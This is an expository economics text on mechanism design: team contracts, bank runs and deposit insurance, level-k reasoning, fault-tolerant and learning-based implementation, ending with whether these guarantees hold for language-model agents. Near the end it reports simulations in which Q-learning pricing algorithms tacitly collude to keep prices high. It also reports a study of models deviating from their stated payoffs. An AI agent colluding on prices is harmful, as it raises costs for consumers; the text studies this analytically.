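These guarantees do not cover teams with increasing returns, where Winter's problem arises. In Yuan's example, doubling the bonuses from 300 to 600 would still leave an equilibrium in which both agents shirk. If one agent shirked, the other would gain nothing on average by working and about 67 by shirking. For the same total of 1,200, a divide-and-conquer contract guarantees that both agents work. Feldman also reports that with increasing returns, no efficient algorithm can always find a contract within a constant factor of the best, unless P = NP.

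Even with diminishing returns, the guaranteed constant fraction can be small. A central step in one of the proofs Feldman presents secures only 1/128 of the benchmark. In some cases, the best contract has one very profitable equilibrium, but the most profit that any contract can guarantee is much lower.

### Unequal pay in experiments

Experiments give the principal some reason to worry about bad equilibria. Bernstein and Winter cite work by Brandts and Cooper in which people who would have benefited from one another's participation typically became trapped in the equilibrium where nobody took part.

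Sebastian Goerg, Sebastian Kube and Ro'i Zultan tested equal and unequal rewards in a laboratory experiment published in 2010. They found that unequal rewards could raise productivity by helping team members coordinate, but the effect depended strongly on how the members' efforts combined. In another 2010 experiment, by Antonio Cabrales and colleagues, some subjects acted as principals and offered contracts from a fixed menu, and the others chose which principal to work for. Both groups cared about fairness, but their choices depended more on avoiding uncertainty about what others would do.

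Resentment could still undermine the cheapest contracts, because they leave the lower-paid agent almost indifferent between working and shirking. If Nora's bonus is 5.1 and Omar's is 2.6, Omar gives up only 0.04 on average by shirking, while Nora loses about 2. He gives up about two cents for each dollar she loses, so revenge is as cheap for him as it was for the buyers who told small lies in the experiment by Fehr and colleagues. If he shirked, Nora would still work, but the chance of success would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The principal could raise Omar's bonus to 3, so that he would give up about ten cents for each dollar Nora loses, but the expected wage bill would rise from about 6.2 to about 6.5.

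## Deposit insurance and other guarantees against runs

The mall developer could have avoided the cost of a guarantee by promising to cover each business's losses if the others stayed away. A government makes a similar promise when it insures bank deposits. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, explained why depositors might need this insurance. In their model, an ordinary deposit contract that works as intended in one equilibrium also has a bad equilibrium, in which depositors run on the bank. They presented this as a real-world case in which the difference between implementation and unique implementation is crucial.

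### A bank with 100 depositors

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) gives a numerical example of the model. A hundred people each have 1 to invest, and the investment is worth 1 if they cash it in early and 2 if they wait. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who. Each person later learns only their own needs and cannot prove them, so ordinary insurance is impossible.

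People who invest alone get 1 if they need cash early and 2 if they don't. A bank can reduce this risk by pooling the money and promising 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people in need withdraw, the bank pays out 32. The remaining 68 grows to 136, which gives the other 75 about 1.81 each. The average payoff falls from 1.75 to 1.68, but people who are cautious enough still prefer the bank. Those who can wait do so, because 1.81 is more than 1.28.

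Now suppose everyone expects everyone else to withdraw. The bank can raise only 100 by cashing in all its investments, which is enough to pay 78 people in full. Anyone who waits will get nothing, so joining the queue is better, with a 78 per cent chance of getting 1.28. The run is therefore an equilibrium too. The table shows how the reward for waiting depends on the number of withdrawals.

| People who withdraw early | Payment to each person who waits |
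|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 1.63 |
| 56 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | 0 |

Waiting pays better than withdrawing as long as no more than 56 people withdraw. For a run to start, the number of withdrawals people expect has to rise from 25 to at least 57. Diamond thinks such a large change needs a trigger that nearly everyone sees, such as a newspaper story. The story can be false, because people who know it is false may still expect others to act on it.

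The bank could prevent runs by promising only 1 for early withdrawals, but its customers would then do no better than by investing alone. Any higher promise makes a run possible.

### Suspending withdrawals

A simple change to the contract prevents runs. The bank announces that it will pay the first 25 people who ask and then suspend withdrawals until its investments mature. However many people rush to the bank, it keeps 68 invested, and the 75 people it has not paid later get 1.81 each. Waiting is a dominant strategy for everyone who doesn't need cash early, so only the 25 people who do need it withdraw, and the bank never has to turn anyone away. Any limit from 25 to 56 would work.

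This fails if the bank doesn't know how many people will need cash. Suppose the number could be anywhere from 20 to 70. With a limit of 56, up to 14 people in need would go without money. With a limit of 70, a patient depositor who expected a run would want to join it.

The right payment also depends on the number. If a share t of the depositors need cash, the best early payment in Diamond's example is

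√2 / (1 − t + t√2),

which is 1.31 for 20 people and 1.10 for 70. But the bank has to pay the people at the front of the queue before it knows how many are behind them. If it pays everyone in the queue the same amount, all the uncertainty falls on those who wait. If it pays later arrivals less, people with the same needs get different amounts. Diamond and Dybvig prove that no contract of this kind can share the risk ideally.

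American banks often suspended withdrawals before the government insured deposits. It stopped runs, but it was unpopular.

### Insurance backed by taxes

A government can do something the bank can't, which is to take money back after it has counted the withdrawals. In Diamond and Dybvig's scheme, the bank pays everyone in the queue the full promised amount, say 1.31. The government then taxes these payments according to how many people withdrew, and returns the money to the bank so that it can keep more of its investments. If the number in need is between 20 and 70, the payments after tax are:

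| People who withdraw early | Each person who withdraws | Each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.31 | 1.85 |
| 25 | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| 70 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| More than 70 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Waiting pays more in every row, so nobody withdraws without needing to, and the risk-sharing is ideal however many people need to withdraw. Diamond and Dybvig admit that this result may be too strong, because it assumes that the government can choose any tax. Real deposit insurance does not adjust everyone's withdrawals in this way.

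When exactly 25 people need cash, even a crude and wasteful tax is good enough, because it never has to be collected. The government promises to pay everyone in full, so nobody runs. But depositors must believe that the government could collect the tax if it had to. If all 100 withdrew, they would be owed 128 and the bank would have only 100, so the government would have to cover the other 28. A private insurer would need to hold large reserves to make the same promise credible, whereas a government can rely on its power to tax or create money.

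Depositors must also believe that the government would be willing to pay. A central bank can act as a lender of last resort, lending to banks that cannot raise cash elsewhere. In the model, this works as well as insurance if everyone expects it. But such lending is usually discretionary, whereas a deposit insurance law requires the government to pay. Diamond and Dybvig point out that doubts about whether the central bank will lend can start a run. They cite the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve had the power to lend to failing banks but made little use of it.

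### Contracts that need no government

Other economists have asked whether a bank could prevent runs by itself with a better contract. Green and Lin's *Implementing efficient allocations in a model of financial intermediation* (2003) showed that it could under certain conditions. In their model, depositors visit the bank one after another and say whether they need cash, and the bank adjusts each payment to what it has heard so far. Each depositor knows roughly how many others are still to come.

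A patient depositor who is last in line does better by waiting, because whatever the bank has left will grow. A patient depositor one place ahead can foresee this and waits too, and the same reasoning extends to the front of the line. Only truthful reports of who needs money early survive iterated dominance, but with 100 depositors the argument takes about 100 steps.

Peck and Shell (2003), in *Equilibrium Bank Runs*, found that runs can return if depositors don't know their place in the queue. In their main example, two people deposit 3 each, money left in the bank grows by 5 per cent, and each person has an even chance of needing cash early. People in need value cash much more highly than patient people do, so the best contract pays early withdrawals generously. A patient depositor faces these payoffs:

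| | Other person withdraws | Other person waits |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | 3.1481 or 2.8519, with equal chances | 3.1481 |
| Wait | 2.9945 | 3.1500 |

If the other depositor is sure to withdraw, withdrawing pays 3 on average and waiting pays slightly less, so a run is an equilibrium. The bank can remove this equilibrium by lowering the payment to the first person in the queue from 3.1481 to 3.1463, which makes depositors slightly worse off when there is no run. Peck and Shell calculate that the change is worthwhile only if depositors would otherwise run more than about 0.88 per cent of the time, and that if runs are rarer than this, the best contract is one under which they can still happen.

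This calculation assumes that people panic equally often no matter how little they gain by it. In the example they gain only about 0.2 per cent, and Peck and Shell acknowledge that such a weak incentive might make runs less likely.

Andolfatto, Nosal and Sultanum (2014), in *Preventing Bank Runs*, remove the run without giving up the generous payments. They add a third message, much as Whitmeyer did in the game with two liars. A depositor can withdraw, wait, or tell the bank that a run is under way. Their simplest example has two patient depositors. The table shows one depositor's payoffs, with the small reward for reporting a run set at 0.1:

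| Own message | Other withdraws | Other waits | Other reports a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Report a run | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

If depositors can only withdraw or wait, it is an equilibrium for both to withdraw. A third message lets them report a run, which always pays 0.1 more than withdrawing, so no patient depositor withdraws. When neither withdraws, waiting is better than reporting, so both wait.

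In the full mechanism, a depositor who reports a run gets slightly more than an early withdrawal would have paid, but has to wait for it. The bank immediately suspends payments to everyone further back in the queue. Andolfatto and colleagues prove that this works under Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 assumptions about preferences and returns.

One mistaken or malicious report would leave everyone in line behind the person who made it without cash, however badly they needed it. *Preventing Bank Runs* (Haltom and Sultanum, 2018) describes a more practical version, in which depositors can pay a small fee to move their money into a priority account. The bank suspends withdrawals only if enough depositors do this. Haltom and Sultanum note that little evidence exists on whether this would be feasible.

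### Would the bank really suspend withdrawals?

All these contracts work only if the bank carries out its threats. Andolfatto and colleagues state this condition in the published version of their paper. Ennis and Keister (2007), in *Commitment and Equilibrium Bank Runs*, argue that the condition may fail even in the simple case where everyone knows how many people need cash.

Suppose all 100 depositors rush to the bank and it has just paid the 25th. The authorities now know that a run is under way. Because the queue is in random order, only about 6 of the people already paid needed the money, and about 19 people in need are still waiting. Humane authorities would rather give them something than turn them away, so they allow smaller withdrawals instead of suspending withdrawals, and some of the money goes to people who are only panicking.

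If the authority in Diamond's example applied the same formula to the remaining money, it would offer the next 19 people 1.16 each. Patient depositors who waited would still get 1.64 if the run stopped at the 25th person. If it continued, the authority would have to cut its offer repeatedly. By the time it had paid about 69 people, those who waited could expect only 1.22, less than the 1.28 that the first 25 had received. Depositors who foresee this have a reason to withdraw early. Ennis and Keister prove that runs can then occur in equilibrium if depositors are risk-averse enough.

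They compare this with events in Argentina in 2001. After a run in late November, the government suspended withdrawals but let depositors take out a fixed amount each week, and some depositors obtained court orders to withdraw everything. A substantial share of deposits left the banks after the suspension began.

A visible limit on withdrawals can also encourage people to withdraw their money before it applies. In 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission allowed money market funds, which are somewhat like banks, to suspend withdrawals during heavy redemptions. In March 2020 investors appeared to rush out of some funds because they feared a suspension, and in 2023 the Commission removed the funds' power to suspend withdrawals in this way.

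### A promise the ECB did not have to keep

Governments can face runs too. Investors who fear a default demand higher interest, which makes default more likely. In the summer of 2012, Italy and Spain were paying much more to borrow than Germany. The European Central Bank (ECB) announced that it was ready to buy the bonds of euro countries in difficulty. The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set no advance limit on the amount.

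*The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2016) estimates that the announcements lowered interest rates on Italian and Spanish two-year bonds by about 2 percentage points and left German and French rates unchanged. The announcements began with a speech on 26 July 2012 in which ECB president Mario Draghi promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Nearly two years later, the programme was still unused, according to Central Banking's *ECB paper quantifies OMT benefits*.

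The fall in interest rates is what we would expect if the promise had removed a bad equilibrium. But rates would also have fallen if investors thought the ECB might buy risky bonds at a good price, so we cannot tell from the fall alone which explanation is right.

The promise was also less binding than an insurance law, because the ECB would help only countries that accepted strict conditions and kept full discretion over when to start and stop. Investors evidently found it credible enough. In July 2026, an ECB statement carried by Mondo Visione still listed a later programme, the Transmission Protection Instrument, as available.

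### What guarantees encourage banks to do

Insurance costs nothing in Diamond and Dybvig's model partly because the bank's investments are safe. Real banks choose how much risk to take, and insured depositors have little reason to care, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. A safe loan would return 104 and leave the owners 4. A risky loan would return 120 or 60 with equal probability, so it loses money on average. But the owners would keep 20 if it succeeded and lose nothing if it failed, so they would gain 10 on average. They choose the risky loan, and the insurer pays 40 half the time. Uninsured depositors who understood this would withdraw or demand more interest.

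In the 1980s, many American savings and loan associations that were already insolvent used insured deposits to make risky investments, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. According to a Cato Institute essay critical of the 1983 paper's influence, 20 countries had explicit insurance when the paper appeared and 87 had it two decades later.

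Later research by Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu found that banks in countries with generous insurance took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis but were safer during it. Overall, the harm in normal times was larger than the benefit during the crisis, though good supervision reduced the harm.

Diamond and Dybvig expected deposit insurance to require regulation, and noted that insurance can protect depositors while punishing the owners and managers of a failed bank. Keister suggests taxing banks' short-term debts, which in his model can make runs less likely and improve the use of resources.

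Another common remedy is to limit the insurance so that large depositors still have a reason to watch the bank. But these depositors can still run, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The insurance limit was $250,000 per customer, and more than 90 per cent of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, but most depositors stayed until the bank announced a loss and tried to raise money. On 9 March they withdrew $42 billion, and they were expected to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, for a total of roughly 85 per cent of the bank's deposits.

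The bank's losses were real, so the run was not a pure panic like the one in the model. But uninsured depositors had not restrained the bank as it took the risk, and then they all left at once. Three days later the authorities guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. Like a threat to suspend withdrawals, a limit on insurance is hard to enforce once a run has started. Large depositors who expect another rescue have less reason to watch their banks, so the limit may fail to prevent either runs or moral hazard.

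Dybvig argued for complete deposit insurance in an interview with the Olin Blog (2017), where he doubted that uninsured depositors are useful monitors of banks. Complete insurance would remove their reason to run, but supervisors would have to control the banks' risks on their own.

### Holding enough to pay everyone

A bank that held only cash and very safe short-term assets could always pay its depositors, so it would need neither insurance nor suspension. Economists call this narrow banking. The United States took a similar approach to stablecoins, digital tokens that companies promise to exchange for a dollar each. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers to back every token with at least a dollar of cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt or similar assets. It also forbids them to pay interest to holders, and deposit insurance does not cover the tokens.

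Full backing prevents a run only if the backing is safe. The company behind the stablecoin USDC had $3.3 billion of its reserves in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed. The token's price fell below 90 cents and recovered after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

Like a bank that promises only 1, a narrow bank cannot turn long-term investments into money that people can withdraw at any time. Businesses that need long-term loans therefore have to find them elsewhere, possibly at a higher cost.

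## Limited reasoning and learning

A unique equilibrium helps the designer only if the agents reach it. They might work it out in advance, or find it by trial and error if they use the mechanism often. Vincent Crawford points out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* that both can fail. A new mechanism may have to work the first time, before agents can learn from experience, and a complex one may be too hard to learn.

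### Level-k reasoning

Level-k theory describes how people play a game that is new to them. It starts from an anchor, which is how people think others would act on instinct. Each player believes that the others think one step less than they do, so a level-1 player chooses the best reply to the anchor, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In a labour-market experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2017), levels 2 and 3 were the most common. About 30 per cent of players were at level 1 or below, and 25 per cent were at level 4 or above.

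In Whitmeyer's game with two liars, the anchor decides everything until the designer adds the third message, C:

| Anchor | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Others tell the truth | Every level tells the truth | Every level tells the truth |
| Others lie | Every level lies | Level 1 sends C, higher levels tell the truth |
| Others choose at random | Level 1 is indifferent | Level 1 sends C, higher levels tell the truth |

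The third message therefore works for anyone who thinks at least two steps ahead. In general, a level-k player's message survives k rounds of elimination. Most people can manage two rounds, but the Abreu–Matsushima example with 101 reports needs about a hundred, unless people already anchor on the truth.

### The same outcome at every level

De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, found that limited reasoning gives the designer almost no extra freedom if she wants a single outcome in each state, even though agents who misjudge one another may accept outcomes that no equilibrium would produce.

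They illustrate this with an example from Crawford. A buyer's value and a seller's cost are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The buyer and seller each name a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least the seller's. If the anchor is a random price, a level-1 buyer with value v bids 2v/3, and a level-1 seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/3. A buyer with value 0.5 then bids 0.33 and never trades. He would do better to bid 0.5, which is what a buyer with value 0.75 bids. This pattern of trade is therefore not incentive compatible, so no equilibrium of any mechanism could produce it.

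But the pattern depends on how far people think ahead. A level-2 buyer with value 0.5 bids 0.44. If a level-1 seller with a cost of 0.1 asks for 0.4, this buyer gets the item, but a level-1 buyer with the same value does not.

De Clippel and colleagues suppose that the designer doesn't know anyone's level and wants the same social choice function f at every combination of levels from 1 to some maximum of at least 2. They prove that f must then be incentive compatible. Take a level-2 agent who expects the others to be at level 1. If he sends his own message, the outcome is f applied to everyone's true types. If he sends the message he would send as another type, the outcome is f applied to that false type and the others' true types. His own message is a best reply, so he cannot gain by posing as the other type. When the two types lead to different outcomes, he must strictly prefer his own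 message, because an indifferent agent might send either one.

This condition is also sufficient if the anchor is truth-telling. The designer simply asks for everyone's types. Level-1 agents tell the truth because they expect others to, level-2 agents do the same, and so on. Neither Maskin monotonicity nor Bayesian monotonicity is needed, because agents whose reasoning starts from truth-telling never reach the bad equilibria.

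A random anchor can make implementation harder. Suppose two people each have type a or b with equal probability, and both want option x if their types match and y if they don't. A level-1 player who thinks the other's message is random expects the same lottery from every message that could be best for either type, so no mechanism can make this player reveal their type.

When types are independent and values are private, a designer can avoid this problem by asking each agent to report a type and a number between −1 and 1. She uses a type report if its number is zero. If the numbers are unrelated, she replaces type reports that come with other numbers with random draws from the prior. A level-1 agent who expects random numbers from the others therefore faces the same odds as if the others were truthful, and does best to report the truth with a zero. Higher-level agents expect zeros and truthful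 reports, so they do the same. De Clippel and colleagues warn that zero may be an obvious choice, in which case the anchor would not be random. They want experiments to establish what people's anchors are.

A designer who accepts several outcomes can do more. *Mechanism design with level-k types* finds that a buyer and a seller can always trade efficiently under level-k reasoning, which is often impossible in equilibrium. One likely reason is that efficient trade can take place at many prices, so the price may vary with the traders' levels.

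Small modelling mistakes also matter less with level-k agents. Making an equilibrium robust to such mistakes is very demanding, but *Continuous level-k mechanism design* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2023) shows that robustness requires essentially no extra conditions when agents are level-k.

### A few faulty agents

Some agents may not behave as any theory predicts. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, assumes that up to m of the n agents are faulty, which means they may do anything, whether by mistake or out of malice, and that nobody knows who they are. In equilibrium, each of the other agents must be sending the message that is best for them whatever the faulty agents do, and the outcome must still be one the designer wants.

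The second requirement rules out the second-price auction. Bidding truthfully is best for Ivy whatever Hal does, but if Hal mistakenly bids 12 for an item worth 6 to him, he gets it.

Eliaz shows how to tolerate m faulty agents under complete information if m is below n/2 − 1. This takes at least five agents for one fault and seven for two. With seven agents, his mechanism works as follows:

- If at least five agents announce the same state and an outcome wanted in it, they get that outcome.
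- If exactly four do, the other three can replace the outcome by agreeing on an alternative. They must all like it no better than the original if the announced state is true.
- In all other cases, the agents play an integer game.

Three dissenters are necessary because two could both be faulty. The social choice rule must therefore satisfy a stronger condition than Maskin's. Whenever the designer drops an outcome, there must be an alternative that at least m + 1 agents previously liked no better than the dropped outcome and that at least one of them now prefers to it. A rule that always picks one agent's favourite is Maskin monotonic but fails this test. The rule must also satisfy no veto power.

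This protection against faulty agents weakens the guarantee of uniqueness. If all agents are sure that nobody is faulty, the mechanism may have bad Nash equilibria. Eliaz argues that these are fragile, since each agent would have to predict exactly what the others believe about possible faults, but he acknowledges that this argument is open to criticism.

He also suggests treating people who are still learning the game as faulty. If there are few enough of them at any time, the outcome is right in every round, even while they are learning.

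### Trial and error in Maskin's mechanism

If most agents are learning, the designer needs to know what behavior the learning leads to. In *Adaptive dynamics and the implementation problem with complete information*, Cabrales (1999) found that a version of Maskin's canonical mechanism does surprisingly well. In his model, many people play each role, and occasionally one of them may switch to any message that does at least as well as their current one against what the others are doing.

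The integer game helps these learners because, when agents disagree, one of them can usually gain by announcing a higher number and the true state. Disagreements therefore keep changing until they become agreements. Someone with a preference reversal breaks any agreement that leads to a wrong outcome. An agreement on the truth lasts because any dissenter does strictly worse. Cabrales proves that the agents reach a wanted outcome with probability one and stay there. He needs somewhat stronger assumptions than Maskin's, including a way to punish unjustified dissent, and he gives no limit on how long learning may take.

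Mechanisms that rely on weak dominance are less stable. A learner has no reason to avoid a weakly dominated message while it earns as much as the alternative, and enough people may drift towards it to upset the equilibrium. Cabrales argues that virtual implementation faces a similar problem as the error shrinks. In the earlier energy example, an error of 1 per cent required a fine below 0.2, while the choice of fuel was worth up to 100. People who ignore such small losses may drift too.

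Whether a mechanism leads to the wanted equilibrium also depends on how people learn. Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied a mechanism that relies on weak dominance. The population can settle on an unwanted equilibrium if higher-earning messages spread faster, but it reaches the wanted one if people switch to their best replies and every message is in use at the start.

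Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, asked which goals a mechanism could achieve with such learners. Their main condition, quasimonotonicity, differs from Maskin's only in how it treats ties. If preferences change but everything each agent ranked strictly below a wanted outcome stays strictly below it, that outcome must still be wanted. Strict rankings matter because these learners may switch to a message that is only equally good, so an agreement is stable only if anyone who departs from it ends up strictly worse off. With at least three agents, the condition is sufficient if the designer can always punish each agent with an outcome strictly worse than the wanted one.

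Their mechanism is finite and uses a modulo game. Its mixed equilibria do not trap these learners, because telling the truth never hurts anyone while the group disagrees. Eventually they all happen to tell the truth at the same time, and then nobody wants to change their report. In a 2003 laboratory experiment by Cabrales and colleagues, a similar mechanism produced the desired outcome 80 per cent of the time. The success rate was substantially lower when the designer had no strictly worse outcome to use as a punishment.

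### Making replies move together

Learners can also miss an equilibrium by overreacting. In the example of three towns that share a flood barrier, let the weight g on each other town's type be 0.6. Suppose each town replies to the reports it saw in the last round and expects the others' types to add up to 1. If all three overstate their types by 0.1 in one round, each will understate by 0.12 in the next and overstate by 0.144 in the one after. The swings will grow until the reports reach the ends of the scale.

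Ollár and Penta's payment, 2.2 × 0.6 × rᵢ × (R − 1), stops this reaction. If the designer raises the 0.6 to 0.9, each town's report shifts in the same direction as the others' errors. An overstatement of 0.1 leads to one of 0.06, then 0.036, and the errors shrink toward zero without swinging back and forth.

A game is supermodular if raising one player's action makes the others want to raise theirs. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that under many kinds of learning, players' actions in such games end up between the lowest and highest equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, the players reach it. Laurent Mathevet used this property to design mechanisms that are easier to learn.

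The designer must not make the reaction too strong. If she raised the 0.9 to 1.2, errors would grow in one direction. With types spread evenly from 0 to 1, there would be a second equilibrium in which every town adds 1/3 to its type, up to the maximum of 1.

Laboratory evidence supports the general idea. The Groves–Ledyard mechanism, which collects money for public goods, penalises people for contributing differently from others. If the penalty is heavy enough, each person's best contribution rises when others contribute more. Cabrales and Serrano cite experiments by Yan Chen with Charles Plott and with Fang-Fang Tang that confirmed theoretical findings about the mechanism's stability. People converged better to equilibrium when the penalty was heavy.

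### Two kinds of regret

Other learning rules require only a record of past rounds. The long-run behaviour of players who use them may not resemble a Nash equilibrium, because players who respond to the same history can end up coordinating their actions.

A traffic light shows how coordinated actions can be stable. It gives one driver green and the other red, with equal chances. Each does best to obey if the other does, although they are not choosing independently. This is a correlated equilibrium. More precisely, let σ be a probability distribution over combinations of messages. It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i, every message mᵢ that i might send and every alternative mᵢ′,

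Σ σ(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(mᵢ′, m₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the others' messages. Knowing which message they are about to send, agents cannot gain by replacing it.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that a form of regret matching leads to correlated equilibria. Each learner looks back at the rounds in which they sent their current message and calculates how much more they would have gained by sending a different one. The larger this gain, called internal regret, the more likely they are to switch to that message. External regret is a cruder measure that compares the learner's whole record with sending one fixed message in every round. Learners without external regret are sure to approach the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria, but not necessarily the set of correlated equilibria.

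Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, show how much this difference can matter. In their example, two sellers have no costs and their customers always buy from one of them. A seller who charges p while the other charges p′ gets a share 1/(1 + e^(p − p′)) of the market, and the competitive price is 2. Suppose both charge 10 in 99 per cent of rounds and 990 in the rest:

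| Pricing over all rounds | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Follow the pattern | 9.9 |
| Always charge about 8 | 7.1 |
| Always charge about 983 | 9.8 |

No fixed price does better than the pattern, so neither seller has external regret. But in the rounds at 10, each earned 5 and could have earned about 7 by charging 8. Sellers who also avoided internal regret would make that switch, which would break up the pattern. Nisan and Zerah prove that learners without external regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices in this market, although in their simulations of a similar market, standard algorithms converged to the competitive price.

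### A mechanism for regret-matching agents

A designer who wants regret-matching agents to reach the right outcome has to remove bad correlated equilibria as well as bad Nash equilibria. Banerjee and colleagues show that she can do this with a finite mechanism if and only if her social choice function is Maskin monotonic. They assume complete information and allow lotteries and transfers, and their result holds even with only two agents.

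In one simulation, a buyer values an item at 12 or 20, and a seller's cost is 2 or 8. The designer wants a price of 6 if the value is 12 and the cost is 2, and a price of 10 otherwise. Suppose the value is 12 and the cost is 8, but both agents claim that the cost is 2. The price would be 6, so the seller would lose 2. The mechanism lets her challenge the claim and sell half a unit for 3 instead, which loses only 1. If her cost really were 2, she would earn 4 from the original deal and only 2 from the challenge, so she would not challenge a true claim.

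Each agent reports both numbers twice. The designer treats second reports as claims and uses what agents say about themselves in their first reports as possible challenges. As in the mechanism of Chen and colleagues, occasional lotteries after a challenge give agents a reason to be truthful about themselves. Fines then remove the false claims:

- The buyer's false claim conflicts with the seller's first report, so he pays a large fine. He avoids it by making a true claim.
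- The seller may also make a false claim that conflicts with her own first report. A tiny fine then leads the buyer to state her cost correctly in his first report. The designer fines the seller because her claim conflicts with his report, so she corrects it.

Correlation doesn't help the agents avoid these fines. Whether a claim deserves a challenge depends only on the claim and the true state, so an agent who makes a harmful false claim expects a fine whatever they know about the others' messages.

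Starting from random messages, the simulated agents needed about 200 rounds to converge. With the unmodified mechanism of Chen and colleagues, they typically needed 2,500 or more, and the transfers along the way were much larger. Banerjee and colleagues give a formula for external regret, so Hart and Mas-Colell's result does not by itself explain why the learners converged.

The simulation also covers only one state, and the designer's pricing rule would fail in another. Suppose the buyer's value is 12 and the seller's cost is 2, but both claim that the cost is 8, so the price is 10 instead of 6. The buyer's preferences are the same whether the cost is 2 or 8. The seller's lower cost only makes her keener to sell the whole unit at 10, and she cannot sell more than one. Nobody has a preference reversal, so the rule is not Maskin monotonic. The designer could fix this by aiming to trade slightly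 less than a full unit, because a seller with a low cost would then accept a lower price for the rest than one with a high cost.

### Learners that avoid dominated actions

Nisan and Zerah identify a broad class of learners, called domination-avoiding, for which iterated dominance is enough. These learners eventually almost never choose an empirically dominated action, meaning one for which some alternative would have earned strictly more in nearly every past round. The class includes learners without internal regret, learners who always choose the best reply to the others' past behaviour, and several standard algorithms. It also includes versions of these that learn separately for each of a finite number of circumstances, such as the prices charged in the last round.

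Their theorem covers any finite game that domination-avoiding learners play repeatedly. In the long run, the share of rounds in which they choose an action that iterated dominance removes falls to zero. The proof requires that, at each step of the elimination, a single alternative action be strictly better than the one removed. An action that is dominated from the start does worse than its alternative in every round, so the learners drop it. Actions that were worthwhile only against the dropped ones then do worse in nearly every round, so the learners drop those too.

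In the three-message game, such learners would first stop lying and then stop sending C, without needing to reason about each other. The theorem doesn't establish how much time a long chain of eliminations would take. It also doesn't cover weak dominance, because an action that often ties with the best alternative is not empirically dominated. For example, a bidder who keeps losing in a second-price auction may never learn that a false bid is a mistake.

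In the pricing game, iterated dominance removes every price except those very close to the competitive one, so sellers that avoid dominated prices cannot keep prices high. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, however, sellers using Q-learning did keep prices high, typically capturing about 70 per cent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits.

A Q-learning algorithm estimates the value of each action in each situation as its immediate payoff plus the expected later payoffs. Suppose both sellers in the earlier example charge 10 and earn 5 each. One could earn about 7 by cutting its price to 8. But if this led to even one round at the competitive price of 2, where each earns 1, the seller would gain about 2 now and lose 4 later. A Q-learner can learn this and keep charging 10, whereas a domination-avoiding learner, which evaluates actions only by their immediate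 payoffs, would cut the price.

The same foresight could make a mechanism with a unique equilibrium fail if the same agents use it repeatedly. In the Abreu–Matsushima example, Alice and Carol both prefer oil to the nuclear power that the authority wants. If they faced the mechanism every month, each might keep lying and accept a fine of 1, because avoiding the fine today could mean losing the oil in every later month.

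## Whether the guarantees carry over to AI agents

Q-learners and regret-matchers learn a game by playing it, while language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, can read the rules of a new game. Companies now use language models as agents that write code, place trades and negotiate for their users. These agents can read a long contract and check its arithmetic, which may help when a mechanism is complicated. But a proof of uniqueness also assumes that the agents care only about the payoffs in the table, follow the argument to its end and decide separately from one another.

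### Do they follow the stated payoffs?

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied agents that could check a partner's work at their own expense. An agent can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35. Alternatively, it can give up that reward and pay a fee to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe. The team then succeeds, which is worth 1 in total, and the agent gets a share of this. Checking pays for the agent only if

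share > 0.35 + fee.

With a fee of 0.10, for example, the agent needs a share above 45 per cent. If its share is smaller, checking still benefits the team but leaves the agent worse off. In this version of the game Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour, so the agent had nothing to predict.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, followed the theory very closely. It never checked when its share was just below the boundary and always checked when its share was just above. Across nine fees, its switching point differed from the predicted one by 0.013 on average. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, checked in 97.9 per cent of the cases in which checking left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 per cent. Both always identified correctly which option paid them more, so they had not misunderstood the game. In their written reasoning, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's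 safety first.

A dominance argument eliminates a strategy only because it gives the agent a lower payoff than another strategy would. Suppose both agents in Whitmeyer's three-message game care as much about each other's payoff as about their own. If one lies, the other can lie too, which gives them 0 each, or send C, which gives the sender 1 and the liar −1. The total is 0 either way, and telling the truth would lower it to −2. Neither agent has a reason to stop lying, so the equilibrium in which both lie, which C had removed, is back.

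An agent that follows the payoffs also has to know whether the others do. In the original version of that game, sending C is better than telling the truth if the other agent is more than 20% likely to lie. Sol might therefore have good reason to send C if it played against a model it could not identify.

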